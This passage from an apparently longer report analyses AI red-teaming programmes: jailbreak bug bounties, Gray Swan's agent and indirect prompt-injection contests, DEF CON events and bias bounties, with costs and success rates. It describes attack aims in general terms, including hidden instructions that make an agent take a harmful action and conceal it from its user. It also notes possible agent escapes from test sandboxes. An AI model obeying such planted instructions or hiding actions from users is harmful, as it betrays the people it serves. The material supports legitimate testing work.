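OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the number of questions to five. It covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex. OpenAI (2026) made this programme permanent on 9 July 2026 and doubled the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 would be in scope only through 27 July, while GPT-5.6 would remain. A continuing programme suits models that change this quickly, because a clean result for one model may be weak evidence about its replacement.

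OpenAI opened its separate Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March 2026, mainly for flaws in agents and other products. For example, it pays for reports of hidden instructions that reliably make a user's agent leak private information, agents that do something forbidden on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, and ways to evade account bans. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a digest of a press report. Pogorelec reported that by November 2026 OpenAI was offering a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical security flaw in ChatGPT.

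*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Google's maximum bounty as $20,000, for the most serious class of flaw in one of its most important AI products. The highest-ranking flaws include an AI system taking harmful actions for an attacker and a leak of sensitive user data. Google also pays for findings about theft of a model's confidential parameters, but not for jailbreaks or hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

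In the table, a dash means that the programme's description gives no results.

| Programme | Scope | Entry | Top reward | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first classifier test (offer announced August 2024) | Universal jailbreaks, ten CBRN questions | Invitation | $15,000 | 183 active testers, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public challenge (February 2025) | Eight chemical weapons questions | Open | $20,000 | Four entrants passed, one with a universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid |
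| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (May 2025) | Universal CBRN jailbreaks | Application or invitation | $25,000 | Published by classifier version, not by round |
| Anthropic, continuing programme (rules of March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks, biology questions | Application | $35,000 | One high-risk vulnerability in the production classifiers (January 2026) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 biology bounty (August 2025) | One prompt for ten biology and chemistry questions | Application or invitation | $25,000 | — |
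| OpenAI, continuing biology bounty (July 2026) | Universal biology jailbreaks | Application | $50,000 | — |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Agent flaws, company secrets, account integrity; no jailbreaks | Public | $7,500 (press report) | Six rewards (2026 forum post) |
| Google, AI bounty (as described in 2026) | Harmful agent actions, data leaks, model theft; no jailbreaks | Public | $20,000 | — |

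### What other companies accept

Most AI companies offer outsiders much less than this. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. The sample comes from lists by the market research firm Gartner, so it includes makers of chatbots, coding assistants and data science tools as well as the large model developers.

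The researchers found no way to report a security flaw to 96 of the 264 companies (36%), not even an email address. About 40% of the 264 ran a bounty that paid for some kind of flaw, and 16% invited detailed reports but paid nothing. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The study's figures for particular flaws are based on far fewer companies. Jailbreaks were in scope at three of the 11 companies that addressed them (27%), and prompt injection at ten of 14 (71%). Most of the 264 companies took no public position on either. If one of the 11 changed its policy, the jailbreak figure would move by nine percentage points.

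The policies were more likely to cover AI flaws that closely resemble ordinary security problems. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it, as did all eight that mentioned flaws in authorisation. Harmful or insecure output was in scope in ten out of 22 policies, and hallucination in one out of seven. Companies readily pay for reports of AI flaws that expose somebody's files because they would have paid for reports of the same exposure before they had any AI.

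Piao and colleagues classed nine companies, including Microsoft and Meta, as actively supporting reports of AI flaws. Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to refine its rewards and how it assessed reports. It published a separate table of severity ratings for AI flaws. Meta explained when it would pay less, such as for a flaw that gave only limited internal access. It still excluded some AI flaws, citing poor reproducibility as one reason.

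A company may fix AI flaws that its bounty policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Piao and colleagues also could not see the terms of private bounties, which account for much of the paid work on jailbreaks. Their figures describe what a tester could learn from public rules before deciding whether to work on a product.

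The problems companies accept reports about differ greatly from those the public complains about. The researchers compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably contains too many embarrassing chatbot answers and too few data leaks that got little publicity. Even so, testers who look for the failures that most often reach the news will usually not be paid for finding them.

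### Should the scope be wider?

The forum post argues that the large developers' bounties are too narrow. It notes that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and that its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum.

These figures are weak evidence that OpenAI underpays. The $250 average covers at most six rewards, so one large award would raise it substantially. OpenAI's security bounty also began with mostly small rewards. According to the post, the safety programme began in July 2025, but OpenAI announced the public launch only in March 2026, so few people may have known about it for much of that time.

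The post suggests that the most likely explanation for the low number is that OpenAI's systems are already robust. It also suggests that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may interpret the rules strictly to save money. OpenAI could help outsiders choose between these explanations by publishing how many reports it receives and why it rejects them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI rewarded six reports out of seven or six out of 700.

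OpenAI says it keeps the scope narrow because it wants to pay for reports that lead to fixes. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A report must describe a flaw that an attacker could use to cause material harm and that OpenAI could address with a clear set of steps. A tester who shows that ChatGPT can still produce forbidden content has usually identified a real weakness, but may not know how to fix it.

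Another reason Google has given for excluding jailbreaks, quoted by Piao and colleagues, is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This makes sense for a rude poem, which only the person who asked for it sees, but not for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, because the victims would be other people. The forum post accepts much of Google's scope but argues that it should include dangerous information, which seems right.

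Google's other reason is that preventing every jailbreak may be impossible. This is more persuasive, but it would also apply to many prompt injections, which have no simple patch either and for which both Google and OpenAI pay. Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection has an obvious victim who did nothing wrong, and a company would find it hard to dismiss the leak of a customer's emails as expected behaviour.

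A better argument for excluding ordinary jailbreaks is that the developer already knows they exist. Paying for more examples would teach it little and could cost a great deal, because testers would keep submitting slight variations to collect the reward. A bounty on hallucinations would have the same problem, since it would mostly reward whoever typed in the most questions. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this by paying for jailbreaks only where they have built a specific defence and want to know whether it works, so a successful attack gives them new information.

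This narrow scope leaves large gaps. Anthropic's current bounty covers biology, so it doesn't test whether the same classifiers would stop someone seeking help with a chemical weapon, even though chemical weapons were the subject of the 2025 challenge. Neither biology bounty pays a tester who discovers that a model encourages self-harm or tries to blackmail its user. The forum post proposes that every developer pay for findings of harmful scheming by a model, as well as of substantial help with cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Developers could add these categories one at a time, with a fixed test for each, as they did for biology.

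The post also calls for a much lower standard of reproducibility than OpenAI's 50%, and for easier entry to the private programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI both prefer applicants with experience, which is hard to get without being admitted somewhere. The post suggests a practice environment with no confidential material, where newcomers could show how they approach a problem and a language model could grade their attempts. This would probably cost a developer little, since Anthropic already uses language models to grade submissions and let anyone enter its 2025 challenge. The team that won that challenge might have been turned away from a programme that selected people by past experience.

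## Prize contests on shared testing platforms

Prize contests usually admit anyone who registers, and contestants can attack many companies' models through one website. In 2023 Sander Schulhoff and colleagues ran HackAPrompt, an early example that offered about $35,000 in prizes to people who could trick language models into abandoning their instructions. More than 2,800 people took part and submitted over 600,000 prompts, which the organisers published for other researchers.

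Gray Swan has since turned such contests into a regular business. In September 2024, Dziemian's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* offered $40,000 in bounties to people who jailbroke as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. Kahn reported that some open models from Chinese companies lasted only minutes, and that clever contestants usually broke even the best-defended models within about a day. Gray Swan's later contests range from a side event for the DEF CON 33 conference, with four prizes of $250, to competitions with six-figure prize pools.

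### How a contest runs

Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with prizes sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that contestants attacked agents built on 22 models, some not yet public, from eight companies. The agents did 44 simulated jobs with simulated tools, so successful attacks hurt nobody. In one job, the contestant tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Another example in the rules is a homework helper that should not finish a student's whole assignment, like the tutor imagined earlier.

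Under the rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, contestants did not know which model they were attacking, and Gray Swan could disqualify them for trying to find out. This made it harder to target a particular company. New targets appeared in four weekly waves, which gave latecomers a chance. An automated judge ruled on each submission immediately, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to human experts from the UK institute or its American counterpart, which Gray Swan (2025) announced as a co-judge only four days before the contest ended.

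Contestants had to write their attacks by hand and keep them private until 30 days after the contest. They could score only once for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour. About half of the $171,800 pool, $86,000, went to the people who broke the most combinations, in a single wave or overall. Gray Swan divided another $45,000 among contestants in proportion to their number of successful attacks, and set aside $25,800 for $300 bonuses to the first person to break a model on every target in a wave. The first 50 newcomers to succeed got $100 each. The top ten contestants could also get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute.

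The remaining $10,000 was for finding harmless requests that the agents refused. This gave developers a reason not to enter models as over-cautious as Anthropic's prototype classifiers.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, held in late 2025, had a smaller prize pool of $40,000 and harder conditions for success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which contestants planted instructions in material such as an email, a web page or a code file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and concealed it from its user. For example, an agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the inbox summary it gives the user.

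Contestants in the Arena could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if they liked the agent's response. The platform hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each person, because many people would otherwise have started with the model at the top.

### What the two contests found

| | Agent Red Teaming | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
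| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | About $86 |

In the 2025 contest, contestants got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had listed. Results varied more between models in the Arena. Contestants there succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with at least one success in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four were a trial round). On Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, they succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, with at least one success in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

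Claude models resisted attacks best in both contests. Anthropic had proposed the Arena and advised on its design, so the scenarios might have suited its models. But contestants probably didn't attack Claude less vigorously, because the models' names were hidden, and Claude also did best in the earlier contest, which several of Anthropic's rivals co-sponsored. Both results, however, come from Gray Swan, which sells testing to these companies.

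More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rate of attacks on each model with the model's score on a difficult science test and found a correlation of -0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to break. With only 13 models, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time. Differences in how companies train their models seemed to matter more.

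### What a success costs

In both contests, prizes came to only a few dollars for each working attack on an advanced AI model, but a good deal of the cost lay outside the prize pool. Gray Swan's staff had to build the simulated jobs and run the platform, somebody had to pay for computing time on well over a million conversations, and government experts handled appeals.

Contestants did most of their work unpaid. In the 2025 contest, they made about 900 attempts each on average. If each attempt took one minute, the average contestant earned less than $6 an hour, and most probably earned much less, because the largest prizes went to people near the top of the leaderboards. If a contestant's prizes came to less than $100, Gray Swan also held back the payment and carried the money over to future contests. Even a keen contestant may not earn much. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa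 testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer who began because he found it funny to watch the models fail, and who made $10,000 from more than 1,000 Arena challenges in nearly a year.

The sponsors also learned less than the number of successes suggests. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were at most 968 combinations to break, so the 62,000 successes averaged at least 64 per combination. The prize money came to at least $177 per combination. A developer probably learns little from the sixty-fourth way to break the same model in the same scenario, though it may learn something from the second or third.

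Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies before counting, but still counted an attack with one changed word as new. A study of automated attack tools, reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), suggests that this matters. Researchers ran two tools against the same small model, and one found 7,132 working attacks while the other found 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, the attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the other copy.

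That test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four experiments. They suspect the tools found a few tricks and kept rewording them. Human contestants have an incentive to do the same when a scoring system pays them to reuse a trick on another model or scenario.

Price per success is a poor way to compare the value of programmes, because it doesn't account for how hard success is to achieve. Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge paid its four successful entrants an average of $13,750, nearly 5,000 times the price per success in Agent Red Teaming, but success in Anthropic's challenge was far harder.

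### How to read a success rate

Published success rates are hard to compare because organisers calculate them differently. Zou and colleagues give an overall rate of 12.7% for the 2025 contest, but they divided successes by user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts. Dividing by attempts gives about 3.4%. In the Arena, contestants succeeded in 3.2% of attempts but in 12.8% of the attacks they chose to submit for judging. Comparing the first contest's 12.7% with the second's 3.2% would wrongly suggest that agents had become four times safer in under a year.

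Contestants also affect the rates by choosing how long to spend on each target. The Arena's contestants made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. Under the 2025 contest's scoring rules, a skilled person who broke a combination had little reason to try it again, while someone who kept failing could add hundreds of unsuccessful attempts. This may have made the models look more robust than they were.

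The Arena's ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the success rates. Most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. But the gap between two models depends partly on the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly when it operated a computer through screenshots, and contestants succeeded in 16.2% of those attempts. Without those scenarios it would still have come last, but by much less.

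A few contestants accounted for much of the success. Dziemian and colleagues looked for near-identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios and found five groups. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person's entries, the paper might have lacked its most striking result. Three other people each wrote all the attacks in one of the other groups, and the fifth group had more than one author.

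Organisers therefore can't treat 464 participants as 464 equally useful tests of a model. A model may seem robust because the one person who could break it didn't enter, lost interest or worked on something easier. Successful attacks also accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the Arena, with no sign that contestants were running out of them. Contestants may have sustained this rate partly by reusing old ideas, but it gives developers no reason to think that the contest found every attack that works.

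Contest rates don't measure how likely an attack is in everyday life either. The Arena's contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a criminal would often have to guess both. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the extra filters that some normally put around a model, and ran most models without step-by-step reasoning.

For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack. That claim is too strong because, although the contest gave attackers unusually good information, a real attacker might have more skill, more time or better tools than the contestants. OpenAI later tested an automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a replica of the Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports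 that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a figure of 13% for human red-teamers.

OpenAI ran that comparison itself, and it compared a share of scenarios with a share of attempts, which are different measures. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether the human results are an upper limit.

Averages can also hide which scenarios are riskiest. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% includes 24 scenarios in which nobody succeeded. If contestants had spread their attempts evenly across scenarios, the rate in the other 13 would have been about 1.4%. A company using an agent for a job like one of those 13 should care more about the rate for that job than about the average.

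Contests are better at finding failures than at estimating how often they occur. One verified attack shows that a model can fail in a given way, even if contestants' effort was uneven. Because contestants attempt the same tasks on many models, contests can also expose weaknesses shared by several companies' models, which no company would find by testing only its own. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such competitions a "unique way to assess" how secure AI systems are under attack.

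### From a contest to a test set

Successful attacks from a contest can be reused to test later models. Zou and colleagues put the 2025 submissions through a stricter automated judge, then kept up to five good attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, which left 4,700. They tried these on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attack per behaviour succeeded for between 20% and 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

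Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine attacks per combination, 2,679 in all, which let them quickly test models that had not been in the Arena. On one such model, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the attacks worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had run each contest attack only once per model, and some attacks that worked during the contest failed when they retried them on the same model.

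A test set made this way tends to overstate the robustness of the strongest models, because their scores depend largely on resisting attacks that people wrote for weaker ones. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But contestants produced only 44 usable attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, less than 2% of the set.

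The sets also go out of date as attackers and developers learn, so Gray Swan repeats the contest with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, which makes open-weight models, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

Access to the attacks is unequal. After the Arena, each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received all of the attacks. The public got the test environments and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. Outside researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full set, but they can't inspect the set to see how varied the attacks are.

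Microsoft was more open with LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people tried to get hidden instructions past specific defences. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025 (MSRC, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025). *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) links to a public copy of the data. Publishing the data lets anyone study the attacks or build a defence, but it also gives the attacks to criminals and lets developers train their models on the test. Gray Swan's restrictions make more sense for attacks that still work on widely used products than for those that developers have already dealt with.

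Gray Swan also has a commercial use for the attacks. Its 2025 rules told contestants that it did not train its defences on their attacks. Forbes later reported that the company used Arena data to train both Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, which filters the inputs and outputs of customers' models. Gray Swan may have changed its policy in the meantime, but contestants deserve to know whether it did, since their poorly paid work may be improving a product it sells.

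The public may also benefit from this work. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, with 17 benchmarks and results that anyone may reuse with attribution (Gray Swan, 2026). The company used its contest experience to develop the part on indirect prompt injection. It says it pays for these public evaluations itself and keeps control of what they report.

### The contest of October 2026

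On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Kahn reported that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November. According to Reflection's report, the targets included production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Testing these harnesses should make the results more relevant to real products than those of a contest with simplified agents.

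More capable agents also make a contest riskier to host. An agent that can browse, write code and use a computer might escape the simulated environment and cause damage outside it. Gray Swan told Kahn that it attacks its own environments before a contest, has other organisations do the same, and watches for signs that an agent has escaped. The public contest uses models with their safeguards in place. Gray Swan sometimes offers models without safeguards in private contests, but only to vetted people who have signed nondisclosure agreements.

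The rules require a human to operate each AI agent being tested. Gray Swan bars participants from this and future contests if they are caught ignoring an agent that has started doing something it shouldn't. These rules make someone responsible for stopping trouble early, but they limit how much testing one person can do.

Gray Swan does not seem to have published results yet. Developers would learn more from the number of scenarios that nobody broke, and from how many different people broke each of the others, than from the total number of successful attacks, which will probably attract the most attention.

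### Contests that pay for new kinds of failure

Gray Swan decides in advance what counts as a failure, so a computer can judge thousands of attacks a day. Other organisers have asked entrants to discover the failure themselves. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000, including a top prize of $100,000, for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task asked models to finish a famous saying with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending instead.

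The Inverse Scaling Prize awarded eleven third prizes but no second or top prize, because its organisers judged that no entry met the standard for either. They wanted a strong effect that held across many models and mattered in practice. Many entries had one of these qualities, but a task with all of them was evidently much harder to find. The organisers still got eleven useful sets of test questions for a fraction of the advertised sum, but the large prize was harder for entrants to win than it had appeared.

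In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 through the competition website Kaggle for previously unknown flaws in gpt-oss-20b, its new open-weight model. Each entrant could report up to five issues, and a panel from OpenAI and other AI laboratories judged them. Because entrants could download the model, they could test it on their own computers with any automated tools and as many attempts as they liked. OpenAI said it would publish a report and a set of tests based on the findings the judges accepted.

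A contest like this is more likely to find problems its sponsor never thought to look for. It is also harder to judge, since experts have to decide whether each report is new, real and serious, and two good reports may have nothing in common. Gray Swan's contestants learn within seconds whether an attack has worked, while an entrant in OpenAI's challenge could spend weeks on a suspected flaw before learning whether the judges agreed that it was one.

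## Hackathons and public testing events

Testers at a live event can ask the judges in person what is wrong with a report, whereas an entrant in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contest could wait weeks for a verdict. An event's fixed date also gives people a reason to start. The organiser can provide laptops, access to a model, lessons for beginners and someone to work with. Open-ended bounties offer little of this, so they mostly attract people who already know how to look for flaws.

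Events give people much less time, however. Someone who spends the first of two days learning the tools will rarely get far into a difficult problem. Afterwards, participants go back to their jobs, and promising results may go no further unless somebody pays for more work.

### Public contests to find bias

Twitter's 2021 contest began after many users complained that the company's tool for cropping pictures in previews was racially biased. Twitter analysed the tool, published its findings and partly withdrew the tool. It then gave outsiders the model and one week to find harms that its own researchers had missed. The winning entry, from a doctoral student, showed that the tool favoured faces that were slim, young and light-skinned.

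Five winners shared $7,000, and about 25 other entrants got nothing, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*. Judges gave more points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful algorithms, objected that this scoring discouraged testers from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. It also noted that Twitter paid nothing to the users who had first raised the problem.

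Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch complained that Twitter had opened up a "relatively unimportant algorithm" while the ones that chose users' posts and advertisements stayed closed. He was right, but a company could sensibly try a new kind of contest on a tool it had already half abandoned. It is more disappointing that Twitter never held another. The research firm Forrester had predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties in 2022, but by November 2024 Twitter was still the only company known to have run one on its own product.

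Some of the organisers of Twitter's contest founded Bias Buccaneers, which held its own contest in 2022. There is no public announcement of the winners. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the Twitter team, went on to lead the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and helped organise the first Generative Red Team event at DEF CON in August 2023. More than 2,000 people took part, and each had 50 minutes to attack models from eight companies. That is enough time for a newcomer to show that a model fails, but hardly enough to measure how often it does.

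In May 2024, Humane Intelligence opened the first of ten planned bias bounties, with $9,900 in prizes, and asked entrants to build on the data that DEF CON participants had collected. Beginners looked for gaps in the data and wrote prompts to fill them. Advanced entrants built a model to predict whether a prompt would produce a harmful answer. The second bounty was about recognising extremist images. The third, with the Indian Forest Service, was largely about choosing sites for planting trees, which is far from testing AI companies' products.

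Most of these contests were open to people who could not code, but the winners still came mainly from quantitative fields such as engineering and computer science. Letting more kinds of people enter evidently did not give them an equal chance of winning a prize.

The US Defense Department ran a bias bounty in 2024 that required no coding and was open to anyone in the United States. Participants had about six weeks to elicit biased responses from an open-source language model in situations relevant to the department. The top three entrants won a total of $16,000 from the $24,000 pool, and 32 people who passed the qualifying stage received $250 each. The winner, the security professional Keith Hoodlet, showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

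The department promised a second bias bounty, but Kucenko, Dennler and He found no information about it when they surveyed bias bounties in late 2024. In January 2025 the department instead announced the results of a medical exercise run with Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three models on tasks such as summarising patients' notes, and reported over 800 possible flaws. Doctors can spot dangerous omissions in a summary that most hackers would miss, but many of the reported flaws may turn out not to be real.

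In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority worked with Humane Intelligence on a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in AI models, both in English and in their own languages. The authority chose testers for their knowledge of local languages and cultures, which even a large crowd in Las Vegas would have struggled to match.

### One bad answer at DEF CON

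The second Generative Red Team event, in August 2024, set testers a harder task than the first. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its safety filter, WildGuard. The organisers wanted evidence against the claims in the model card, not just examples of bad behaviour, and they made those claims ambitious so that testers would have plenty to disprove.

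Suppose, for example, that the imaginary homework tutor is documented as refusing 99% of requests for finished homework. Even if that figure is correct, a tester who makes 200 such requests has an 87% chance of getting at least one finished answer, so one finished answer is poor evidence against the documentation. But if the tester asks for 50 history essays and gets ten, luck is not a believable explanation, and the developer knows which kind of request to investigate. *To Err is AI* draws this distinction between an individual failure and a systematic flaw.

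The distinction matters most for claims about how often a model fails. If one answer could help someone make a weapon, a single verified failure may be serious regardless of the average failure rate. Most submissions at DEF CON were attempts to get past the safety filter, but few involved risks that serious.

Proving a systematic flaw took far more work than finding a jailbreak. Testers had to gather prompts on one theme, judge the model's answers and write an argument about what the answers showed. The software recorded every prompt, which stopped testers from reporting only the attempts that suited their case. But they could not use it to label answers as harmful or harmless, so they had to explain their judgements in a free text box. The organisers thought a labelling tool would have helped more than any other addition.

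One security engineer arrived with a series of single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. He did better after the judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples. These awards attracted so many jailbreaks that, at the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying $50 for them and required evidence of a more general failure. This frustrated him again, but after several conversations with the judges he produced two reports worth $500 each and won a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

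He earned $2,350 altogether, almost a third of the $7,400 the organisers paid out. They believe he would have given up without the small early awards. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that small payments can keep people going while they learn to do something harder, a use that Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments did not test.

The judges also had a heavy workload. *To Err is AI* compares each of the 200 submissions to a scientific paper in need of peer review. To save time, the judges first checked whether a report concerned anything important, and sent most back at that stage. They sometimes had to decide whether a chemical formula in one of the remaining reports was dangerous, or whether to count a religious image as harmful when one culture forbids it and another celebrates it. They had legal experts available, which an ordinary company's review team might not have.

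The organisers concluded that the event would have failed if they could not have talked to participants in person. A company that required the same evidence through an online form could not talk to participants this way, and would probably receive many more weak reports. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found a similar tension in online reporting, where testers want short forms and recipients want detail.

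The reports led to several changes in the model card. A participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, although the card implied that OLMo was suitable for all common uses. The judges added a warning against using OLMo for legal advice. Other documentation, which the participants had not seen, already contained such a warning.

The judges also found that the organisers had connected the WildGuard filter to OLMo more permissively than expected. When the filter caught a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, when it should have inserted a refusal itself. Some of the successful jailbreaks therefore revealed this mistake, which makes the event a poorer guide to OLMo itself.

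*To Err is AI* claims that the new warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who submitted invented cases to courts. That seems optimistic, because a lawyer who does not check whether a case exists probably would not read a model card. The jailbreaks may be more useful to the developers, who planned to use them to improve later versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

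### The hackathon in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended, but did not require, that federal agencies invite outsiders to attack AI systems and report what they found. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* reported that the Defense Department was to coordinate these "AI Hackathons" with the departments of Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, among others. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes their purpose in its summary *Trump's Plan for AI* as crowdsourced testing for vulnerabilities.

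There is no clear public sign that any agency has done so. In a March 2026 summary of its work on the plan, NIST (2026) listed evaluations of American and Chinese models, an automated system for attacking agents, draft guidelines and several workshops. The only hackathons it mentioned were to help its staff experiment with AI.

NIST's list is not conclusive, because the Defense Department was supposed to lead and might have held a closed event. CDAO, the Defense Department office behind the bias bounty, supported an AI hackathon in San Diego from 16 to 19 June 2026. But the hackathon's purpose was to build software for military users, so it does not count as the public testing event the White House had proposed.

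### Apart Research

Apart Research, a nonprofit, has run weekend hackathons on AI safety research since November 2022. Teams usually have 48 hours to produce a report, which might describe a new test, a defence or a policy proposal. The strongest teams can continue in the Studio, a program of four to six weeks that helps them turn their idea into a research proposal. Some then enter a fellowship of four to six months, where they aim to publish a paper.

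Hackathon prizes are small for the number of people involved. In November 2025, Apart Research expected more than 1,000 participants at its largest event so far, which had just over $20,000 in prizes, or about $20 each if divided equally. Participants also get expert feedback and, at some events, $400 of free computing per team.

The figures in the table are Apart Research's own. The earliest come from its funding request, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, and the latest from its page on the event site Meetup. A dash means Apart gave no figure.

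| | First 13 hackathons | Spring 2025 | November 2025 | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathons | 13 | 42 | 45 | 55 |
| Participants | Over 900 | Over 3,500 | Over 5,000 | Over 6,000 |
| Reports submitted | 168 | — | 485 | — |
| Peer-reviewed papers | — | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| People placed in jobs | — | 26 | 30 | — |

Apart received about one report for every five participants at its first 13 hackathons, but one for every 13 participants at later ones up to November 2025. Teams may have grown, or Apart may have counted more people who signed up online and soon left. At one well-documented site in Bogotá, 25 people produced 11 reports. If teams elsewhere were of similar size, only about 1,100 of the 5,000 participants submitted a report.

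The number of papers is also hard to interpret. It stayed at 22 while Apart added at least ten events, but it may be out of date, because Apart also reported a new paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, between June and November 2025. The papers also came out of the fellowship, where people had months of supervision, so they aren't the product of a weekend's work alone.

By November 2025, about 30 people, or one participant in 170, had found jobs through Apart Research's programmes. The true figure may be higher, because Apart kept limited records of people at local sites, but some of the 30 would have found similar jobs anyway. Apart gives the example of a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, largely because of a hackathon in March 2024. Someone with that record could probably have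 found a similar job without the hackathon. No independent study has compared Apart's participants with similar people who did not take part.

Some hackathons produce material that other organisations can use directly. METR got hundreds of test tasks and met potential recruits through its work with Apart. Results from another hackathon went into a report on the risks of many AI systems interacting.

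Apart's organisers also see value in having many teams try different solutions at once. Before a hackathon on AI and biosecurity in April 2026, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) expected over 100 teams and argued that the teams' attempts could help show which problems are tractable. This is plausible for problems that a team solves, but if every team fails, the problem may just take longer than a weekend.

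### Paying for what comes next

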